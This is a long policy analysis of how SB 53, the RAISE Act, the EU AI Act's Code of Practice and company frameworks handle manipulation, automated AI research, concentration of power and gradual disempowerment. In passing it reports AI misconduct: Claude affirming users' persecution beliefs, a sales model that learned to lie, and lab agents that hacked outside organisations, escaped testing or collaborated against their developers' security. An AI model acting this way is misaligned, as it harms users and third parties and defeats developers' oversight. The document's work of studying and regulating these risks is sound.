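Some of the required documents could indirectly provide useful evidence. A developer that supplies a government department with a new or substantially modified frontier model for use, rather than testing, has deployed that model and must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. The developer can redact details to protect national security, but it must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted report for five years. The public might therefore learn that a special government version of the model exists. If the department gets the ordinary model with looser terms of use, the developer may not have to publish anything.

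The confidential summaries of internal use could show whether a company's best model is far ahead of the one it sells, and whether tests have found hidden behaviour. The summaries need not include who may use the unreleased model, how much computing power each person can use, or whether anyone can run the model without leaving a log. Those facts would reveal more about exclusive access than another test of the model's abilities would.

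New York's office might use its rulemaking power to request a list of the people who can change a model's weights or remove its safeguards. It could justify the request by saying that the list would also help prevent catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

The office also has some leverage over ownership, because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the penalty for failing to file one is up to $1,000 a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Anthropic took in that much about every half second in the third quarter of 2026. New York's Attorney General could also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to file a required document, which is less than ten minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that rate.

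## Do the laws reach gradual disempowerment?

In gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and households each replace people with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost and convenience, until people in general have little influence over the economy, culture and the state. Unlike when one company comes to dominate an economy, no group has to gain the influence that others lose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover this risk, and it would be hard to add to them because the harm comes from millions of separate decisions, most of them made by people who don't develop AI.

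Bengio and colleagues classify AI's effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks, separate from malicious use and malfunctions such as loss of control. The harm categories in the two state laws all concern misuse or malfunction.

### Why institutions serve people

The best-known version of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People also steer these systems openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but the paper argues that the systems' dependence on people matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. For example, shops stock coffee that people like because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Even a dictator needs taxpayers,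 clerks and police.

Rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, provide a partial historical test. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to listen less to everyone else.

### How AI could weaken that dependence

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI could eventually compete for nearly all mental work, including the jobs people would otherwise move to. A company whose managers review every decision would then lose business to one that lets AI decide. Students and employers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the change. Consumer spending now makes up about 70% of US GDP, but people would become less important as customers as their wages shrank.

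In culture, ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a practice that ruined the communities that adopted it usually died out with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and even consume much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

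A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It could also automate much of its police force and civil service. AI might draft laws so complex that citizens would need AI to explain them.

Losses in one area would speed up losses in the others, because companies could spend their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising for more automation. Some remedies would only shift the problem from one area to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy what they need, but they would rely on government payments, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

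Every AI system involved could be doing what its user wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports a simulation of this in simple grid worlds, where an AI assistant helped one person while a bystander was present. The bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings when a capable assistant inferred and pursued its user's goal, and in 27% when it tried to keep its user's options open instead. Grid-world results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real economy, but they show that an assistant can serve its user and still harm others.

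### Gradual disempowerment, takeovers and coups

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt event that causes human extinction or permanently cripples civilisation, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. An accumulative risk consists of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. For example, years of AI-assisted fraud, propaganda and cyberattacks might leave banks and governments too weak to survive a crisis they could otherwise have managed.

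Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it doesn't need a triggering event. People's influence could fade while shops stayed open and elections took place on time. It differs from a deliberate seizure of power because nobody has to plan it and because company owners and ministers could become as powerless to change course as everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a terrible form of gradual disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps even get richer, but most economic activity has little to do with what they want. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in human extinction. The relative form requires far fewer assumptions because it doesn't depend on governments letting their citizens starve.

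*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stalled while there were still even a few essential jobs it couldn't do, the people doing those jobs could bargain or strike. But after the progress of 2026, it would be rash to rely on AI stalling in time.

### Ownership, votes and law

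One objection is that people can keep power without working. Retired people do little paid work, but governments protect their pensions because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. If the law continues to protect property and elections, people could own the machines, live on the profits and vote on how to use them.

These examples show that people can keep their rights long after they stop being economically useful. But in both cases the state still depends on its people. Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

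Ownership may also protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. Suppose a family's assets grow by 5% a year while an AI-driven economy grows by 30%. After ten years, the family is 63% richer, but its share of the economy has fallen by about 88%. A family that held shares in the whole stock market would do much better, unless most of the growth took place in private companies. People without savings would have to rely on their votes.

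### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reason to expect that people will still have work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and its owners would use it where it earned most.

Suppose an AI tutor running on one chip teaches in half an hour what a human tutor teaches in an hour. If the chip could instead earn $100 an hour analysing contracts, half an hour of tutoring would cost $50 in lost income, so a school would save money by hiring a person for less than $50 an hour. But if chips became plentiful enough to cost $1 an hour, the school would have no reason to pay the human tutor more than 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage therefore means people can still sell their work, but it doesn't guarantee them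 a living wage.

People can also keep their jobs but lose the influence that used to come with them. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to be physically present. AI most threatens the jobs of networkers, who guide large organisations. Myerson suggests that the growth of this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread in the twentieth century, and he worries that AI could reverse the trend by letting fewer people direct larger organisations. Nurses and electricians might then be fully employed while few people had any say in how companies and government departments were run.

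### Could aligned AI warn people?

If AI systems really served their users, they could warn people that they were losing influence and help them resist. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, since their proposed remedies include AI delegates that represent people's interests and tools that help large groups bargain.

Good advice doesn't remove competition, however. Suppose 100 companies each ask an honest AI adviser whether to replace their staff. The adviser tells each one that society would be worse off if every company did so, but that a company that refused would lose its customers. All 100 might want a law to stop them, and AI might help them draft it. The law would have to survive lobbying by AI suppliers and competition from countries without such a rule.

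Dependence on advice could be a problem in itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a way to calculate a person's loss:

loss = what the person could have achieved alone − what the person can expect to achieve after taking the advice

Both amounts are measured against the person's original goals. If someone could have reached 60 on some scale alone but can expect only 50 after years of advice, the loss is 10. A good adviser would raise the 50 above 60, making the loss negative. But in the paper's model, as the adviser gains influence, the person becomes less able to manage without its advice, even if the person's goals never change. A society that depended on AI advisers to detect its loss of influence might have the same difficulty.

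### What conversations with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of disempowerment in actual AI use. Sharma and McCain wrote it at Anthropic with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Using a tool designed to protect users' privacy, the team searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for those that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not reflect their values.

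Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, which the researchers treated as making disempowerment more likely. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe cases daily.

In some conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages to send, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions on how long to wait before replying. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude endorsed users' elaborate beliefs that someone was persecuting them.

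Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had given feedback on. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave the conversations containing such cases a thumbs-up more often than average. That supports one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a company that trains its models on users' approval could unintentionally encourage dependence.

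The study is weak evidence for the rest of the argument because it examined single conversations, which couldn't show whether people were losing influence over their employers or governments. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured. They suggest the two may be connected, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. Nobody has shown this happening across an economy.

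### Labour's share of income and other indicators

Workers' share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, even as electricity and computers spread, according to the figures that Kulveit and colleagues use. A large and lasting fall would therefore be striking. A small fall would be weak evidence of AI's effect, because some measures of the share had already fallen by several percentage points in the 2000s, long before modern chatbots.

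A stable share would not refute the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers could therefore be doing well shortly before they lost most of their bargaining power. The authors propose several other measures, including those in the table, but each has weaknesses.

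| Proposed indicator | What a change could mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | AI is replacing people in production | It is hard to separate AI from other capital |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers have stopped deciding | A manager may simply approve whatever the AI recommends |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Markets respond less to people's choices | Much routine ordering was automatic before modern AI |
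| Share of popular content made mainly by people | Culture depends less on human creators | Many works mix human and AI contributions |
| Complexity of legislation | Citizens can no longer follow the law | Laws were complex long before AI |

None of these measures has an agreed level at which people would count as disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as an open research question.

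### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said that people in the industry shared this view because they thought the outcome inevitable, whether or not they thought it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo quotes someone building AI at a large lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option.

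The argument became a public quarrel between companies on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and had described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently argued for keeping people in control.

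Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would be worth the loss of self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He added that some automation might need to slow down or stop, for example if it threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without enough supervision.

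He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its original report.

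Commentators disagreed about how much to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in control once superintelligence exists.

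Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear for a self-driving car, but less clear when tasks accumulate. A tax office might let AI choose whom to audit, then write the letters, hear the appeals and finally draft new rules for a minister to sign. Each step is a task, and nobody has voted to be governed by AI at any point. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describes control as something organisations give away "one delegation at a time". If that is right, the executives could all sincerely oppose a handover and still sell the products that bring it about.

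### Applying the definition

Suppose that over 20 years American companies and public agencies replace most of their staff with models from six developers. Wages fall from 60% of national income to 20%. Elections continue, but officials mostly approve what AI systems draft, and no political party can change policy without using those systems.

Foreseeability might be the easiest element to prove, since the heads of the leading companies have discussed the danger in public. The harm threshold is much harder to meet. With a national income of about $30 trillion, lost wages would come to $12 trillion a year, or 12,000 times the statutory figure for property, but they would probably not count as property, as in the case of the dominant developer. Lost political influence has no dollar value. Many people might even be better off if the government shared out the profits.

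The models' conduct isn't on the list either. They manage warehouses, write reports and process claims, and none has evaded control, because their users wanted them to do this work.

The state could not treat 20 years of purchases as a single incident, because thousands of organisations acted for their own reasons and without a shared plan. In the $1.2 billion investment fraud, it could at least argue that one model was carrying out one scheme.

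The state would also have to connect the harm to a particular developer. A company that supplied a third of the models might have contributed materially, but it could argue that its customers would otherwise have bought from the other five developers. Many organisations would also use models too small to count as frontier models.

The laws might not cover gradual disempowerment even if it caused mass deaths. If food and heating became unaffordable and thousands of people died over a decade, casualties would far exceed the threshold of 50, but the deaths would not arise from a single incident or from any conduct the laws list.

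Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk fits the laws slightly better, because it ends with a triggering event. Suppose hospitals come to depend so heavily on AI that few staff can work without it, and an unsupervised model then carries out a cyberattack that kills 300 patients. A large frontier developer would have to assess the foreseeable risk of such an attack. If an ordinary software fault caused the same deaths, the laws would not apply. The developer would not have to assess how the hospitals had become so fragile in either case.

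### Could a law about developers ever fit?

Courts and legislatures have previously dealt with harms that have many contributors. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women with cancer whose mothers had taken the drug DES while pregnant could not identify which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market, each of which could be liable in proportion to its share. This solves the problem of several suppliers, but the women had a recognised injury and the pills were essentially identical. A disempowered public would first have to persuade a court that its loss of influence was an injury.

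Disclosure laws can apply without proof of injury. California's SB 253, a 2023 climate law, requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and nobody has to prove that one company's emissions caused a particular fire. A comparable AI law could require developers to report how much work their agents do without human approval, or how much money the agents spend. Anthropic's study shows that a developer can gather evidence about its users on a large scale, but SB 53 didn't require the study and wouldn't require Anthropic to repeat it.

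Such reports would help researchers measure the problem, but developers control only part of it. The tax office decides whether to keep its inspectors, and a company that buys a model decides whether managers may overrule it. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. Most of these measures would apply to employers, public bodies and investors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mainly stopgaps, because the more profit people must give up to follow a rule, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and countries that adopted strict rules could fall behind those that didn't.

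McKee is more hopeful about starting small. He reviewed fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost all had started as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. He proposes assigning a named person to every consequential decision, including the standing instructions AI agents carry out, and giving a supervisor the authority to stop the system. He also proposes that organisations publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. A developer could adopt all three measures for its own research, but slowing gradual disempowerment would require banks, ministries and employers to adopt them too. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes duties on an organisation merely because it uses someone else's model.

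## Which other rules cover these risks?

European rules cover more of these risks than SB 53 or the RAISE Act does, and some developers have voluntarily promised more than either state requires. Older laws on elections, fraud, competition and government power also apply to people who use AI to break them. Gradual disempowerment falls outside nearly all of these rules.

### The EU's list of systemic risks

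The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Training the small open model that British researchers built to persuade people took less than a tenth of that amount, so these rules probably wouldn't cover it either.

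The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gives developers one way to comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Three resemble SB 53's harm categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation.

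The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". This can involve persuasion, deception or personally tailored messages, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. The definition does not require death or property loss, or that the harm come from a single incident. The false rumours about polling stations would fit, as would a chatbot that quietly steered a finance minister over many conversations.

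For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also normally arrange for qualified outside evaluators to test the model. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule, though signatories to the Code still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

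Signatories must also look for risks that are not on the list. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on the Code's examples, which include concentration of power and risks to democratic processes and economic security. They then keep the risks that meet the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

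The company has a lot of discretion in that last step. A developer might decide that mass surveillance is not specific to advanced models because older ones are good enough to read a whole country's messages. But it has to report to the Commission's AI Office on how it identified risks, and officials can question its reasoning. SB 53 does not require developers to consider mass surveillance.

Gradual disempowerment could count as a risk to society as a whole, but the Code does not name it. It would also be hard to show that one company's model caused the harm. The Code's loss of control category doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, because it concerns people's ability to direct or shut down a model, not their influence over an economy.

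### Automated AI research under the Code

The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, not as a systemic risk. Its definition of loss of control mentions models that improve themselves or create other models without human direction. A signatory therefore has to consider whether its research agents could escape control, but has less obvious reason to consider whether they could give it an unbeatable lead over its rivals.

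The Code requires more information about research than SB 53. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must tell the AI Office how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Its safety framework must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. If research agents brought forward by 18 months a model capable of helping with biological weapons, these estimates should show the earlier date, whereas SB 53's summaries need not contain any dates.

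The report on a model is due only when the model goes on the market. The Code tells signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life and defines "use" to include their own use, so they should still run lighter tests on a model they keep for themselves. But a company could use a model for its own research for a year without ever writing a full report on it.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has enforced

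The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers these risks. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

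A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the AI Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company must show that it complies in some other way. It could argue that its duty to assess systemic risks doesn't cover manipulation, though the Commission would probably measure its methods against the Code.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow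 to 100.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had hacked outside organisations and the AI Office had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient.

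In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no fine under these powers. It also had not tested the parts of the Code that go furthest beyond the American laws, since the cases concern escaped agents and not manipulation or concentration of power.

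### What the research exemption may exclude

The AI Act's exemption for research before release may protect both companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told her that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, so applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

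The Commission's argument is reasonable, because requiring a developer to manage risks during training would make little sense if everything that happens in training were exempt. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the breach would be in how the company prepared for the tests, not in the tests themselves.

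The argument is weaker for a model the company never intends to sell. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide its interpretation, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company might say that its research agents fit this description. The Commission could reply that research is essential to an AI company's next product, or that an agent able to break into other people's computers affects their rights. No court has decided the question, which will determine how much automated AI research the EU can supervise.

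The Code cannot settle this question. Signatories promise to manage the risks of models they are still developing or using themselves, but the Code is only a way to show compliance with the Act, so it cannot give the Commission power over conduct that the Act excludes. Restricting sales would also achieve little if a model isn't for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that even when a model has been released, a company can answer that it has shut down the offending model and is using another.

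### The separate ban on manipulation

The AI Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to make a choice they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

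Under the Code, developers of advanced models are expected to assess what their models could enable. The ban covers a practice, so it applies to a small company using an old model as much as to OpenAI. It can also apply to a business that builds a manipulative product with someone else's model. The AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

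A chatbot that tricked lonely users out of their savings would probably break the ban. The election cases are harder, because someone would have to show that a changed or missing vote is a significant harm. The Act covers elections more directly by classing AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which triggers duties such as risk management and human oversight. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027. In the meantime, chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI, but this kind of label made no difference to persuasion in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

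### What developers promise voluntarily

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such measures are still voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have changed their policies on manipulation in different directions.

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main risks in its *Preparedness Framework*. The first version, from December 2023, set risk levels for persuasion, with the highest reserved for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o, one of the models in the British persuasion experiments, a medium risk.

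The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher bar than SB 53's. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and said it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures may well stop some manipulation, but the framework no longer requires OpenAI to decide how persuasive a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

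In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models whose manipulative abilities could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. It said its research on how generative AI manipulates people had made such a threshold workable. Anthropic left persuasion out of its earlier policies because it considered the risk too poorly understood. Its voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation, although its SB 53 framework covers the risk.

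All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research. In 2025, OpenAI separated AI self-improvement from a broader category, model autonomy. Its top threshold is either an AI researcher better than any human or a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI promises to halt development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress, would be reached much sooner. Under its older policies, the threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

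Companies can change these promises. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its commitment not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Both positions are understandable for a company acting alone, but they make the promises less reliable as competition increases.

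The policies cover misuse of power least. Anthropic's comes closest, raising the concern that automating research in fields such as weapons, energy or AI could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. Other documents contain broader principles. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", the company's rules for model behaviour reject mass surveillance, and Anthropic's constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. None of these documents sets a test that a model has to pass, or specifies who would stop a chief executive from ignoring it.

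### Could California enforce a wider promise?

SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer that breaks its own frontier AI framework. But the definition of a framework in AGORA's copy of the statute mentions only catastrophic risks, so it is unclear what happens if a company includes a promise about another risk in the same document.

This is likely to happen, since OpenAI uses one document as both its SB 53 framework and its public summary for the EU Code, which requires signatories to set tiers for harmful manipulation. Suppose such a document made three promises. The company would require two people to approve every change to a model's weights. It would not release a model that moved political opinion by more than 15 points in a standard test. If a research model doubled the pace of AI progress, the company would stop using it until a safety review was complete.

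California could enforce the first promise, even though the rule also protects against secret loyalties, because it protects against theft and sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe.

A protocol for limiting political persuasion is probably unenforceable under SB 53, even if a company includes it in its published framework. The act defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and limiting political persuasion does not manage that risk. The Attorney General could still argue that the company published the whole document as its framework, that the law requires compliance with all of it, and that courts must construe the act liberally.

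The third depends on the company's stated reasons. If the company explains that faster research could produce models able to evade control or help with weapons before safeguards are ready, the promise is a way of managing catastrophic risk. If it says only that society needs time to adapt, the promise looks more like the second.

SB 53's ban on false statements has the same limit, so it might not apply to a company that falsely claimed to test for manipulation. The law also excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

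General consumer law fills some of the gap. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is using against OpenAI, and the federal ban on deceptive business practices can apply to a company's false promises wherever it publishes them. The state would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead the public. A company that openly withdrew its promise before breaking it would be hard to sue.

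### The four risks compared

In this table, "covered" means a developer must assess the risk in its own right, or has promised to. "Partly covered" means the developer must do so only in some cases, or can decide that the risk doesn't qualify.

| Risk | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code | Company policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale manipulation | Partly covered: mainly huge frauds by unsupervised models, if they count as one incident | Partly covered: same definition | Covered: one of the four listed risks | Partly covered: Google DeepMind has a threshold, but OpenAI dropped its category |
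| Automated AI research | Partly covered: only where internal use could lead to a listed harm | Partly covered: same limit, but frameworks must give more detail | Partly covered: a source of other risks, and the research exemption may apply | Covered: all three companies have thresholds, which they can change |
| Concentration of power | Partly covered: secret loyalties and some violent coups | Partly covered: same definition, plus limited disclosure of owners | Partly covered: an example to consider, but the company decides whether it qualifies | Partly covered: broad principles without a test |
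| Gradual disempowerment | Not covered: no single incident or listed conduct | Not covered: same definition | Partly covered: companies must consider risks to society, but the Code does not name this one | Not covered: no threshold or required test |

### Election, fraud, competition and constitutional law

Election law mostly applies to the people who run a campaign, not to the developer of the model they use. California makes it a crime to knowingly send voters literature that names the wrong polling place. Since 2019, state law has also forbidden using a bot that hides its artificial identity to deceive people and influence their votes. Free-speech law protects most other political persuasion. Punishment usually comes long after the vote. Douglass Mackey posted false claims that people could vote by text message before the 2016 presidential election, and a jury convicted him in 2023. An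 appeals court overturned the verdict in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

Fraud law covers a gang that directs its model closely, which SB 53 does not. The federal wire fraud statute has no minimum loss, and prosecutors can act before any victim has paid. But they must prove that a person intended to defraud, so the sales model that learned to lie by itself is a difficult case. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a deceptive business without proving intent. Neither approach normally makes a developer liable if it did not know what its customer was doing.

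Competition law can stop a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means, such as contracts that shut out its rivals. It does not punish a company for winning with a better product, so a developer might come to supply most of the country's office work without ever breaking it. Regulators can block a harmful merger in advance, but monopoly cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024 and obtained remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after it sued. If AI research had doubled in speed, a case that long would span about ten years of progress at the old rate.

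Constitutional law restrains governments but mostly does not apply to private companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past phone locations, and lawyers could use that reasoning to challenge AI surveillance. Courts can act quickly when they have to, but someone with standing to sue must first know about a surveillance programme, and officials must then obey the ruling. Criminal law may not deter a president who orders an AI system to do what soldiers would refuse to do. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for exercising their core constitutional powers, which may include some commands to the armed forces.

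## How could the laws be widened, and at what cost?

California began to widen SB 53 in late 2026, mainly to deal with AI systems that escape control or automate AI research. The state government published recommendations on 18 November, and legislators introduced AB 1, SB 11, SB 13 and SB 27 on 7 December. These bills do little about manipulation, concentration of power or gradual disempowerment. Covering those risks would require other changes to the definition of catastrophic risk, and some of those changes would give officials broad discretion.

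### The November report

Governor Newsom ordered the report in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes his order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The order's preamble (*Executive Order N-9-26*, State of California, 2026) mentions people who apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that worked together to defeat their developers' security.

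The state's Government Operations Agency produced the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), sets out the main recommendations:

- The state, instead of each company, would set baseline safety standards.
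- Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

Under state standards, vague promises in a company's own framework would no longer protect the company. Adding harm categories could not fix that weakness. But the standards would cover only the risks that the legislature told the agency to cover, so the definition of catastrophic risk would still matter.

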